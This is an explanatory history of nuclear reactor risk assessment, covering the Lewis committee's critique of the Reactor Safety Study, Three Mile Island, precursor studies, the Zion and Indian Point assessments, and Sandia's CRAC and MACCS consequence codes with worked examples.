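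Lewis and colleagues agreed that deaths from cancer 20 years later should not simply be added to deaths within weeks, since the two are not the same loss, but they thought it equally wrong to omit the cancers. The NRC had repeated the comparisons in its press release of October 1975, which its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), later quoted in a policy statement sent to Congress. The release's only statement about the one-in-a-million accident was that most latent effects would be difficult to detect. That was true, because the 5,000 deaths, at 170 a year, would add only about 1 percent to the ordinary cancer deaths among the people exposed, but few readers would have guessed the total from that statement.

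### The Browns Ferry fire

The team had considered large electrical fires for the draft but had not quantified their risk. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which was started by human error, disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. Violations of the rules for keeping their cables apart made it worse. At the worst point, five and a half hours after the fire began, operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. Their only source of water was a pump meant for the control rods, which was too small to be enough for long, but they repaired the valves in time.

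The EPA cited the fire as a reason to examine common-cause failures much more thoroughly. The team responded by calculating the chance that such a fire would melt the core, which it put at one in 300. It based its estimate of the risk from fires on that figure.

Lewis and colleagues objected to how the team had reached this figure. Four of the valves had worked for five and a half hours, and the team treated this as the average time to failure in a random process. On that assumption, the chance that they would fail sooner was 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. But these valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and stopped when the tank was empty. The group pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one. The group declined to offer a better figure because few of the events in the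 fire were random.

The group concluded that the study had not predicted the fire, because nobody reading it would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. It added that when a great many rare events are possible, one of them is quite likely to happen, so a single surprise proves little. Still, the study team had estimated the risk from fires only after one had nearly caused a disaster, and it could not make such estimates for causes that had not yet occurred.

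### The Lewis committee

Criticism continued after the final report came out. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up the Risk Assessment Review Group, which became known as the Lewis committee after its leader, Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

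The NRC deliberately appointed a mix of past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. Herbert Kouts came from Brookhaven, William Rowe from the EPA, and Walter Loewenstein from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization. The others were Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Fredrik Zachariasen of the California Institute of Technology. Budnitz became a senior research official at the NRC in August 1978, a month before the group reported.

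The group could not say whether the core melt probability was too high or too low, because the study had faults in both directions and the group knew of no way to balance them. The estimate was too high insofar as the team had given operators little credit for the kind of improvising that had saved Browns Ferry, and had let cautious regulatory assumptions influence its choice of uncertain figures. Other faults, such as missing accident sequences and poor treatment of common-cause failures, made the estimate too low. The group was certain only that the study's error bands, a factor of five, were too narrow, but it did not have time to work out a replacement.

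### Completeness and von Hippel's dissent

No analyst can list every possible accident, so the group asked whether the study had missed any that would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one since 1975. Some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others thought unknown accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. They reasoned that several hundred reactor-years of operation should by then have produced warning signs of any major accidents the study had missed. Nobody had noticed any such signs, except possibly Browns Ferry.

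Von Hippel dissented in a footnote, doubting that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the core melt probability was "well below the limit set by experience". By then the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Under the reasoning the Planning Research Corporation had used in the 1960s, that record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's figure of one in 20,000 was 200 times lower, and only calculation supported the difference. His colleagues were more hopeful about the method but offered no independent check on the figure either.

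### Common-cause failures and statistics

The group most harshly criticized the study's rule of taking the geometric mean of two bounds when data on shared failures were lacking. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. Their example was the chance that three neighboring control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. For the lower bound, the study team assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, it assumed a 1 percent chance that all the rods fail whenever one does, which gives 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence for preferring one average to the other.

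The reviewers preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which was based on operating records. In 659 reactor-years, testing had found one shutdown system that could not work, at the Kahl plant in Germany. That is a rate of about 0.0015 failures per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a fault like this goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, or about 4 percent of a year. The chance that the system will not work when needed is therefore about 0.0015 × 0.04, or six in 100,000, which is four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is little evidence, but inspectors had found and corrected a similar problem at the Monticello plant in the United States before the plant started up.

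The team had used the same rule for earthquakes and had also forgotten to allow for the number of pairs of systems that could fail together. Researchers in Los Angeles had made different assumptions and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The group was unconvinced that earthquakes, fires or accidents started by human error were negligible.

It also objected that the team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others without widening the error bands. For example, Peach Bottom had an automatic pump shutoff that made a core melt ten times less likely after a failure to scram, and in 1975 many reactors lacked one.

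The group rejected some common criticisms. It defended the use of expert judgment where data were lacking, as long as the analysts labeled it clearly. They often had not. It thought borrowing failure rates from other industries was the best the team could have done, although some of the estimates, such as those for pipes, spanned several orders of magnitude. The specialists it consulted on human error thought the human error estimates were well done, but nobody had reviewed them in depth.

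The group found that the team's advisers on health effects had not represented the full range of expert opinion. It judged that an upper limit of about five times the study's estimate of latent cancers, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of that range. The study had allowed for a factor of three.

### Readability, peer review and a charge of dishonesty

The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and some thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared twice. Every reviewer the group knew of had trouble following a calculation from start to finish. Other experts could not trust the results without being able to check them.

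The team had also handled comments poorly. One company told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version. When commenters raised concerns about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues calculated from the study's own numbers that it would reach ten times the limit.

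The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published a full review of the study in August 1977, made a more serious accusation. Its executive director, Daniel Ford, told the group that the team had deliberately avoided information that might show safety systems to be unreliable. His evidence was two memos by a team member, E. Gilbert, about quality assurance, the checks that builders follow the approved design. Gilbert wrote that the team could look only for evidence that the checks worked, or it could examine the defects that inspectors had found. He recommended examining the defects, though he expected this to show that AEC audits had caught every major one. The final report omitted the section on quality assurance. Gilbert told the group that opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts in it, while the team said the section was not relevant to the task.

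The group found the charge of dishonesty "without merit" because the team had rejected the first approach, but it strongly disapproved of the team even considering that approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report.

### What the NRC withdrew

Despite these faults, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and move faster. They thought it worked best for ranking accidents by importance. They also complained that the NRC's research and regulation both gave too little priority to the transients, small leaks and human error that the study had found important.

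In the policy statement of 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the findings. It had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" in 1975, but it now withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said it no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. It did not withdraw the report itself, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation.

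The instructions Hendrie enclosed with the statement allowed the staff to use the method to rank accident sequences and the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs, if they took the group's criticisms into account. The staff could not make those probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, or use the consequence model to license individual sites until it had been refined and tested. Anyone comparing reactors with other hazards had to show how uncertain the estimates were and say that it was difficult to place high confidence in figures "well below the values set by experience". Von Hippel had written something similar in his footnote.

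The NRC also told its staff to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study, and to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study. The staff had until 30 June to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment, but the accident at Three Mile Island happened on 28 March, before that deadline.

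## Three Mile Island and the Zion and Indian Point studies, 1979 to 1985

### The accident

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania that had first started up exactly a year earlier. These pumps supply the loop that carries heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Meanwhile the reactor shut down as designed, and rising pressure opened a relief valve at the top of the cooling system. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

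Emergency cooling pumps then started automatically and would have protected the core, but the operators cut the flow sharply. They did so because a gauge showed that the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, was nearly full, and they had been trained never to let it fill. Steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank while the core was losing water. No instrument measured the water level over the core. About half the fuel melted, but the containment held and very little of the radioactive iodine escaped.

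The Reactor Safety Study had already ranked small leaks and human error among the important causes of core melts. Wellock writes that the study had identified key weaknesses behind the accident and that its credibility recovered as a result. It is harder to say that the study anticipated the operators' decision to cut off working pumps. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, the NRC's research director, Minogue (1983), thought that risk analysts could readily have predicted the system failures, but that their models dealt poorly with operators who take a wrong action, as opposed to failing to take a right one.

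An incident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had given warning of the accident. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes, so the core survived. A year later the Lewis committee took comfort in seeing no warning signs of accidents that the Reactor Safety Study had missed.

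The accident was evidence against the study's core melt estimate but did not refute it. US power reactors had run for 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2 percent. At the study's upper bound, a rate about six times higher, it was about 12 percent. The Three Mile Island reactor also differed in design from Surry, so part of the mismatch may come from applying the results for two reactors to all the others. The accident was consistent with the study's other main finding, that most core melts would harm few people, although one accident is weak evidence for that too.

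Two official inquiries recommended more risk analysis. A presidential commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, criticized regulators for concentrating on large pipe breaks. In October 1979 it called for continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, including small leaks, multiple failures and human error. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, went further in its January 1980 report, recommending that the agency rely heavily on quantitative risk analysis when reviewing reactor designs, to decide which accidents deserved attention.

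### Estimating the frequency from real mishaps

The Lewis committee had also asked the NRC to analyze real mishaps with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began this work in June 1979, mostly through a contractor, Science Applications. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reported the results for 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka started with about 19,400 malfunction reports that utilities had sent to the government, selected 529 for detailed review, and classed 169 as precursors, meaning events that could form part of a chain leading to severe core damage.

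For each precursor, the analysts drew one event tree of what had happened and another of what might have followed. If the event was the start of an accident, such as a loss of grid power, they estimated the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail. If a test had found a safety system out of order, they estimated the chance that the system would have been needed in an accident before it was repaired.

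A test at the Maine Yankee plant in February 1973 shows how this worked. Ice from a storm had jammed the valves that fed two emergency pumps, which the plant would need if a small leak drained the reactor. The analysts recorded the fault as lasting 360 hours, half the time between monthly tests. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one such leak per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a leak in 360 hours is about four in 100,000, which they would multiply by the chance that the other means of cooling also failed. But the storm had struck earlier the same day, so the valves must have been frozen for far less than 360 hours. Rules like this let the analysts process 169 events but produced some strange inputs.

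The analysts also had to judge whether operators could have fixed a fault in time. They counted a failure as 0.1 if someone could easily correct it from the control room, 0.5 if it needed a repair at the equipment, and 1 if it could not be repaired quickly. They based the failure rate for backup feedwater systems on just eight events, which added up to 6.1 failures on this scale. The closed valves at Three Mile Island counted as half a failure.

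To get an overall frequency, the analysts added up the chances of severe core damage from the 52 most serious events. Three Mile Island counted as 1, since the damage had happened. The Browns Ferry fire counted as 0.39. An incident in 1978 at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb short-circuited the power supply to many of the instruments, counted as 0.25. The other 49 events added about 0.3 in total. The sum of about 1.94, divided by 432 reactor-years, gives 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one severely damaged core about every 220 reactor-years.

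Minarick and Kukielka gave a range of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's core melt figure. The lower end cannot include the full contribution of Three Mile Island, because that accident alone gives 2.3 × 10⁻³. For individual safety systems and initiating events, many of their estimates agreed with the Reactor Safety Study's within a factor of ten. About 38 percent of the 52 events involved human error.

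### The industry's reply

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, replied in September 1982 that the figure was 30 times too high. According to Minogue, the institute gave operators more credit for improvising, considered the event trees too general to represent real equipment, and thought some of the precursors irrelevant. These objections to the method were fair, but the institute also counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from after 1979, and assumed that repairs made since Three Mile Island had worked. Those changes produce an estimate of the risk in 1982, which is not what Oak Ridge had calculated.

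The dispute over Browns Ferry shows how much the estimates depended on judgment. Three groups of specialists studied the same well-documented fire, and their estimates of the chance of severe core damage differed by a factor of more than 100. Oak Ridge treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while the institute gave it a 5 percent chance. For the loss of the ability to lower the pressure, Oak Ridge used 25 percent and the institute used 6 percent. As a result, Oak Ridge put the chance of severe core damage at 39 percent, and the institute put it at less than 0.4 percent, close to the Reactor Safety Study's one in 300.

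Science Applications, which employed Minarick and Kukielka, appointed a separate team to review their work. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, found the ranking of events reasonable but said that comparing the overall frequency with a risk assessment of a particular plant had "no real meaning". Because the institute's probabilities were lower for nearly every event, they attributed much of the disagreement to a systematic difference in outlook between the two groups.

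The count of precursors was probably incomplete. Minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or ACRS (1983), record that a second review of a tenth of the reports found four more precursors. Oak Ridge estimated from this that it had found 83 percent of all precursors. Davis-Besse was not among the 52 serious events because the utility's report had given too little information about the cutback in cooling. NRC staff objected to counting Three Mile Island as 1 instead of giving it a probability, as the analysts did for the other events. The staff thought this biased the total upward.

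Minogue tried to reconcile Oak Ridge's range, by then revised down slightly to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³, with the average from published risk assessments, about 3 × 10⁻⁴. He argued that the two were "not inconsistent" once Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, because the industry had fixed the causes of all three. The original values for the other 49 events give about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is fairly close to the published average. But the three excluded events supply most of the evidence that the assessments were too low. Leaving them out is reasonable in an estimate of future risk if the repairs worked and no equally surprising event is still to come, but it does little to show whether the assessments had been right about the 1970s.

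A preliminary figure for 1980 and 1981 was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, less than a tenth of the upper end of the revised range. Minogue thought the risk had probably fallen but would not say by how much, because only eight of the more serious events had occurred in those two years.

### The petition to close Indian Point

In September 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to close Indian Point, about 25 miles north of New York City. The NRC feared that Indian Point and Zion, near Chicago, both in densely populated areas, accounted for a disproportionate share of the risk from all US reactors. It was considering requiring extra equipment at both sites to limit the harm from a core melt. In 1980 the staff refused to shut Indian Point but ordered additional safety measures. The commissioners decided to hold a hearing and appointed a task force to advise them on whether the plant could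 run in the meantime.

The task force published its report, NUREG-0715, in August 1980. It concluded that an accident at Indian Point would do more harm than one at a typical site, but that the reactors' design made an accident less likely, so the overall risk was about average. The two reactors kept running. The task force's calculations also gave the NRC a range of possible death tolls, which the agency's chairman sent to the Senate that December. According to the NRC's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982), early deaths ranged from none to 5,000 at a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, and from 700 to 50,000 at one in a billion. The Reactor Safety Study, which averaged over many sites, had given fewer than one and 3,300 for the same probabilities.

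The owners of Zion and Indian Point decided to provide evidence about their own plants to support the argument that a better design offset a worse site. If they could show that the risk was already low, or that cheaper changes would reduce it as much, they might avoid closure and expensive new equipment. Commonwealth Edison, which owned Zion, and the two owners of Indian Point hired Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, a consulting firm that specialized in risk assessment.

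The Zion study came out in September 1981, and the *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* followed in March 1982. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983) that a team of more than 50 experts worked on the Indian Point study for about two years and wrote some 6,000 pages. The team included staff from Westinghouse, which had supplied the reactors' steam systems.

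### Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

John Garrick, a partner in the firm, and his colleague Stanley Kaplan set out the theory behind these studies in a 1981 paper, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They proposed that to describe a risk is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, in which sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk R is the complete set of triplets:

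R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence, because a rare catastrophe and frequent small accidents can have the same product. In their approach, analysts sort the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting with the worst scenario. This gives a curve of the kind the Reactor Safety Study had published, and they argued that the risk should be the whole curve rather than any single number drawn from it.

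The Zion and Indian Point studies separated how often an accident happens from how sure the analyst is about that frequency. They replaced each single likelihood with a range of possible frequencies, each with a degree of belief attached, so the single risk curve became a family of curves. At Indian Point 2, for example, the team's best estimate for an accident that caused any early death was one in 17 million reactor-years, and the team was 90 percent confident that the frequency was no higher than one in 1.7 million.

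The analysts formed these beliefs using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose they give experience elsewhere the same weight as 100 pump tests with one failure, and the plant's own pump then passes 100 tests in a row. The simplest version of the calculation gives a revised estimate of one failure in 200 tests. This method lets analysts combine a short local record with a longer general one, but when the local record is nearly empty, the result depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. Opponents of the plant called such judgments arbitrary where plant data were scarce.

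Defining risk in terms of the complete set of accident scenarios is difficult because analysts cannot be sure they have thought of every scenario. The Indian Point team added an "other" category for accidents nobody had thought of. They gave it a low probability, reasoning that if such accidents were common, they would already have happened and be on the list.

### Earthquakes, fire and wind

The new studies analyzed in detail the external events that the Reactor Safety Study had treated as almost negligible. For earthquakes, analysts estimated how often shaking of each strength would occur at the site and how likely each important structure was to fail at that strength, then combined the two. Both estimates relied on judgment, because very large earthquakes are rare and nobody had tested whole buildings to destruction. The analysts made similar calculations for high winds. For fires, they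 estimated how often one would start in each important area and what equipment it would disable.

The table gives the core melt frequencies for Indian Point as GAO reports them, with the NRC's own estimates for the plants before modification.

| | Indian Point 2 | Indian Point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' study, mean | 1 in 2,100 reactor-years | 1 in 5,300 |
| Owners' study, 90 percent upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
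| NRC estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Main contributors in the owners' study | Fire 43%, earthquakes 30%, loss-of-coolant accidents 10%, wind 9% | Loss-of-coolant accidents 61%, fire 33% |

By these figures, earthquakes would melt the core of Indian Point 2 about once in 7,000 reactor-years, more than 1,000 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for earthquakes. Fire, earthquakes and wind together made up 82 percent of the total core-melt frequency. Without them, it would be about one in 12,000 reactor-years.

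The two reactors stood side by side and had similar designs, yet earthquakes contributed much more to the risk at Unit 2. This was partly because soil had been banked against one side of its containment building and its control room was more likely to fail in an earthquake.

External events also dominated the most harmful accidents. At Unit 2, earthquakes accounted for at least 76 percent of two of the three release categories that could cause early deaths, because an earthquake could damage the core and the containment together. But reviewers thought the estimates for external events were the weakest part of the study. Some said the frequencies of such releases might be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

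### What Sandia found

The NRC hired Sandia to check the plant analyses in both studies, and Brookhaven to help with containment and consequences. Sandia's reviewers spent six months on Indian Point. They looked for omissions and doubtful judgments in the study's analysis of the accidents it ranked highest, and recalculated some of the frequencies.

Their most important finding, at both sites, was that a single broken pipe in the component cooling water system, which cools pumps and other equipment, could lead to a core melt. According to Berry, Brisbin and colleagues' *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study* (1984), the break cuts off cooling to the seals on the reactor's main coolant pumps, and about half an hour later the seals begin to leak 1,200 gallons of reactor water a minute. The emergency pumps that should replace this water need the same cooling system, so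 they fail too, and the core melts.

The Zion study had omitted this sequence, which Sandia ranked first in its revised list. The Indian Point study had also omitted it, and Sandia ranked it as the leading contributor to core melt at Unit 3. The same consultants had written both studies, so the two omissions were not independent. The probability assigned to the "other" category was far too low to cover an accident this likely. Sandia's reviewers acknowledged that estimates of how often pipes break were very uncertain.

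Berry and colleagues also lowered some frequencies, because they thought the Zion analysts had been too pessimistic in assuming that operators could never restore the main feedwater system. They called the Zion study comprehensive and competent overall. In response to Commonwealth Edison's comments on their draft, they corrected several of their own errors and printed the remaining disagreements in an appendix.

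Sandia raised the estimated frequency of core melts caused by hurricanes at Indian Point Unit 2 by a factor of 20. Other NRC reviewers called even this difference "modest in an absolute sense", given how uncertain the analysis was. The NRC's total for Unit 3 was above the upper bound that the owners' analysts had given with 90 percent confidence. The agency did not regard this as a real disagreement, because it thought the study's uncertainty ranges were too narrow. It declined to calculate ranges for its own figures, arguing that errors in the models and accidents left out of the analysis could not be quantified.

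### When the owner pays and the regulator checks

The owners had a motive to prefer low figures because they wanted to keep their plants open. But their study put the core melt frequency at Indian Point 2 about ten times higher than the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which makes deliberate understatement seem unlikely. Paying for the study also gave the owners a reason to act on it. During the work they identified five possible design problems and decided to correct them.

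The study then described the plants as if all five corrections had been made, but the owners later postponed one that would have helped prevent accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. When Sandia's reviewers learned of the delay, the analysts recalculated, and the estimated core melt frequency from such accidents rose by a factor of 17 at Unit 2 and 23 at Unit 3. The original figures had made the plant look safer than it was without anyone having to falsify anything. The reviewers caught this error but could have missed others, because they had assumed from the start that the study's information about piping and instruments was accurate.

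Checking was also much less thorough than the original work. One of Sandia's reviewers found it "difficult to impossible" to evaluate some of the human error estimates because the study did not explain them well enough. The consultants who reviewed the fire analysis said that they could not check every detail without redoing the analysis. In *A Methodology for Reviewing Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Derby proposed a procedure for extracting the few contributions that dominate a risk assessment's result. He tried it on the Zion study and found the three most important initiating events. The procedure helps a reviewer understand the published result, but it would not reveal an accident that the study had left out.

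The plant's opponents told GAO that they lacked the resources for a complete risk assessment of their own, so they could only question the method and look for particular flaws. In practice, the NRC's contractors were the only outsiders able to produce competing risk estimates. GAO did not weigh the owners' replies to the criticisms, partly because the owners were reluctant to provide them while the hearing was under way.

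### The hearing and the decision

The commissioners had appointed a licensing board in 1981 to hear the case. The owners' study played a major part, and the NRC staff presented separate estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the New York Public Interest Research Group and other opponents argued that the study left out sabotage, even though a plant so close to New York might be an attractive target. The NRC replied that nobody could estimate the likelihood of sabotage.

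GAO reported in May 1983, before the board had finished. It concluded that the analysts had identified the main contributors to the risk but could not establish its precise level, and that comparing Indian Point with other plants would be extremely difficult. This was a problem for the proceeding, because the commissioners had mainly wanted that comparison.

The board sent its recommendations in October 1983 to the commissioners, who decided in May 1985 that the risk did not justify closing either reactor. Unit 2 ran until 2020 and Unit 3 until 2021.

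## Sandia's consequence codes, from CRAC to MACCS

Every death toll in these studies came from a consequence code, a computer program that estimates the deaths, injuries, contaminated land and costs that would follow a given release of radioactive material. The Reactor Safety Study team wrote CRAC for its 1975 report, and Sandia later developed CRAC2 and MACCS for the NRC. According to Sandia's *About MACCS*, MACCS is the only code the NRC uses for Level 3 of a risk assessment. The codes' results are conditional on the release happening, so an analyst has to multiply them by the release's frequency to estimate the risk.

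### How the plume spreads

The user first enters the source term, along with the height of the release and its heat, since hot gas rises. The code then carries the material downwind as a plume. Turbulence widens the plume as it travels, and the code assumes that the concentration falls off from the center in a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The standard formula is

χ = Q / (2π u σy σz) × exp(−y² / 2σy²) × [exp(−(z − h)² / 2σz²) + exp(−(z + h)² / 2σz²)].

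Here χ is the concentration in the air, added up over the time the plume takes to pass. It is measured in becquerel-seconds per cubic meter (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Q is the amount released in becquerels, u is the wind speed in meters per second, and h is the height of the plume's center. The formula gives χ at a point y meters to the side of the plume's centerline and z meters above the ground. The standard deviations σy and σz measure the plume's width and depth in meters. Both increase with distance downwind, and do so faster in turbulent air.

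The second term in the brackets assumes that material spreading down to the ground is reflected back into the air. In *Reactor Accident Consequence Analysis Code (MACCS)*, Jow, Sprung and colleagues (1989) explain that MACCS also reflects the plume off the top of the mixing layer, the lower part of the atmosphere in which air circulates freely.

In MACCS, the plume travels in a straight line set by the wind direction at the moment of release, as in most other consequence codes of the time (Young and Chanin, 1996, *Overview of MACCS and MACCS2 Development Efforts*). The wind speed, turbulence and rain can change from hour to hour, but later changes in wind direction do not alter the plume's path.

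Some of the material falls to the ground as the plume travels downwind. For dry deposition, the code multiplies χ by a deposition velocity, which depends on particle size, to get the contamination per square meter of ground. Rain removes more material than dry deposition does, and heavy rain removes more than light rain. A shower over a town can therefore contaminate it badly and leave less material to fall farther downwind.

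The weather during a future accident is unknown, so the code repeats the calculation for many starting times drawn from a year of hourly weather records. It also calculates each plume's effects on the people living in each of 16 compass directions and weights the results by how often the wind blows that way. The output is a risk curve like those in the Reactor Safety Study, except that it assumes the release has happened.

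### A small example

Suppose a reactor releases 10¹⁵ becquerels of cesium-137 at ground level into a steady wind of 5 meters per second. Ten kilometers away, σy might be 500 meters and σz 150 meters. For someone standing under the middle of the plume, y, z and h are all roughly zero, and the formula reduces to

χ = Q / (π u σy σz) = 10¹⁵ / (3.14 × 5 × 500 × 150) ≈ 8.5 × 10⁸ becquerel-seconds per cubic meter.

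An adult who breathes 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ cubic meters of air per second inhales about 280,000 becquerels of cesium-137 as the plume passes. Each becquerel delivers about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ sieverts (the sievert is the unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm), so the adult receives about 1.3 millisieverts. If 10,000 people live there, their collective dose, the sum of the individual doses, is 13 person-sieverts. *MACCS2 Development and Verification Efforts* (Young and Chanin, 1996) cites the International Commission on Radiological Protection's risk factor of 0.05 cancer deaths per sievert, which gives 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 expected deaths.

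Contaminated ground does much more harm in this example. With a deposition velocity of one centimeter per second, the plume leaves 8.5 million becquerels on each square meter. Someone outdoors there for a full year would receive about 150 millisieverts. Allowing for time indoors, the dose would be perhaps a quarter of that, or 37 millisieverts. If all 10,000 people stayed for the year, the collective dose would be 370 person-sieverts, and about 18 deaths would be expected.

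But the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines call for relocating people who would receive more than 20 millisieverts in the first year. If an analyst applies that rule, the estimate loses most of those 18 deaths and gains the cost of moving 10,000 people and cleaning up their town. The estimated number of cancers therefore depends heavily on what the analyst assumes the authorities would do.

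MACCS adds up the doses people receive through seven routes of exposure: the plume they inhale, the plume overhead, contaminated ground, material on their skin, dust that wind or traffic stirs up again, contaminated food, and contaminated water.

### From dose to deaths

For early deaths, MACCS uses a curve with a threshold. Below a certain dose to an organ such as the bone marrow, nobody dies. Above it, the risk of death is

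1 − e^(−H), where H = ln 2 × (D / D₅₀)^β.

D is the dose, D₅₀ is the dose that kills half the people who receive it, and β sets how steeply the risk rises with dose. With β at 5, a dose of half D₅₀ kills about 2 percent of people, and a dose of 1.5 times D₅₀ kills more than 99 percent. Modest errors in the concentration can therefore greatly change the early death toll. Jow and colleagues give D₅₀ for bone marrow as 4.5 sieverts if everyone receives supportive medical care and 3.8 sieverts if only half do.

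For cancer, MACCS roughly follows the linear no-threshold model at low doses. The international commission assumed that small or slow doses carry half the risk per sievert of large, rapid ones, and its factor of 0.05 already includes that reduction. If risk is proportional to dose, a total of one sievert spread over 1,000 people is expected to cause as many cancers as the same total spread over ten. Cancer totals are therefore less sensitive than early deaths to the shape of the plume, but they include cancers predicted among large numbers of people with very small doses, for whom the risk is most uncertain.

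### Moving people and cleaning land

During the emergency phase, which can last up to a week, MACCS divides people into those who evacuate, those who take shelter and those who carry on as normal. The user sets how well buildings or vehicles shield each group. In a test calculation for Indian Point, Jow and colleagues assumed a 30 percent chance that people would leave after one hour, 40 percent after three hours and 30 percent after five. The simulated evacuees moved at about ten miles an hour.

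The code then applies a series of rules to contaminated property. If decontamination can make a place habitable, crews clean it. If cleaning is not enough, people stay away until decay and weathering have lowered the dose. If restoring a property would cost more than it is worth, the code treats it as condemned and counts its value as lost. Young and Chanin list the other costs in the total as evacuation, temporary housing, lost returns on unusable property, and crops. The total is not the full cost of an accident, because it leaves out damage to the reactor, replacement electricity, medical care, shortened lives and lawsuits.

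### Why Sandia kept rewriting the code

CRAC2 came out in 1982 with better weather sampling and a better model of emergency response. Rare weather, such as rain just as the plume reaches a city, can produce the worst results, and a small sample of starting times may miss it. So CRAC2 sorted the hours of the year into weather categories and sampled from each. Sandia used the code that year to calculate consequences for 91 reactor sites.

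CRAC2 still replaced the bell curve of concentration across the plume with a flat strip three standard deviations wide. It assumed that everyone in the strip was exposed to 84 percent of the peak concentration and everyone outside it to none. Many parameters were fixed in the program, which made it hard to test how much they mattered. CRAC2 also allowed only one burst of radioactivity per accident. It checked long-term doses from the ground and from stirred-up dust against separate limits, so a place could pass both checks even if the combined dose was too high.

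MACCS, the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System, corrected all of these problems. It is named after MELCOR, Sandia's code for modeling the meltdown itself. Sandia wrote MACCS for the NUREG-1150 study, whose source terms typically had one release as the core melted and another later, as molten fuel eroded the concrete below. MACCS could model up to four successive releases. Sandia's papers give either 1987 or 1990 as the year the code became public.

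Jow and colleagues ran both codes on the same large release at Indian Point. With the same standard of medical care, CRAC2 predicted 436 early deaths and MACCS 197. MACCS predicted more cancer deaths, 9,950 compared with 7,490. It also used a lower D₅₀ than CRAC2, which would tend to raise early deaths, so other changes must have more than offset this, but Jow and colleagues could not tell which ones. They thought the differences between the codes' results were probably insignificant given the uncertainty in the inputs.

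Work on MACCS2 began in 1991, largely because the Department of Energy needed a code for weapons plants and laboratories, which handle many substances that reactors do not release. MACCS2 added 765 radioactive substances, evacuation routes that do not have to lead straight away from the plant, and a better model of the food chain. Sandia National Laboratories' *MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System* (2021) dates MACCS2 to 1998. A Windows version followed from 2008, meant to reduce user errors and make uncertainty analysis routine. Sandia later dropped the "2" from the name.

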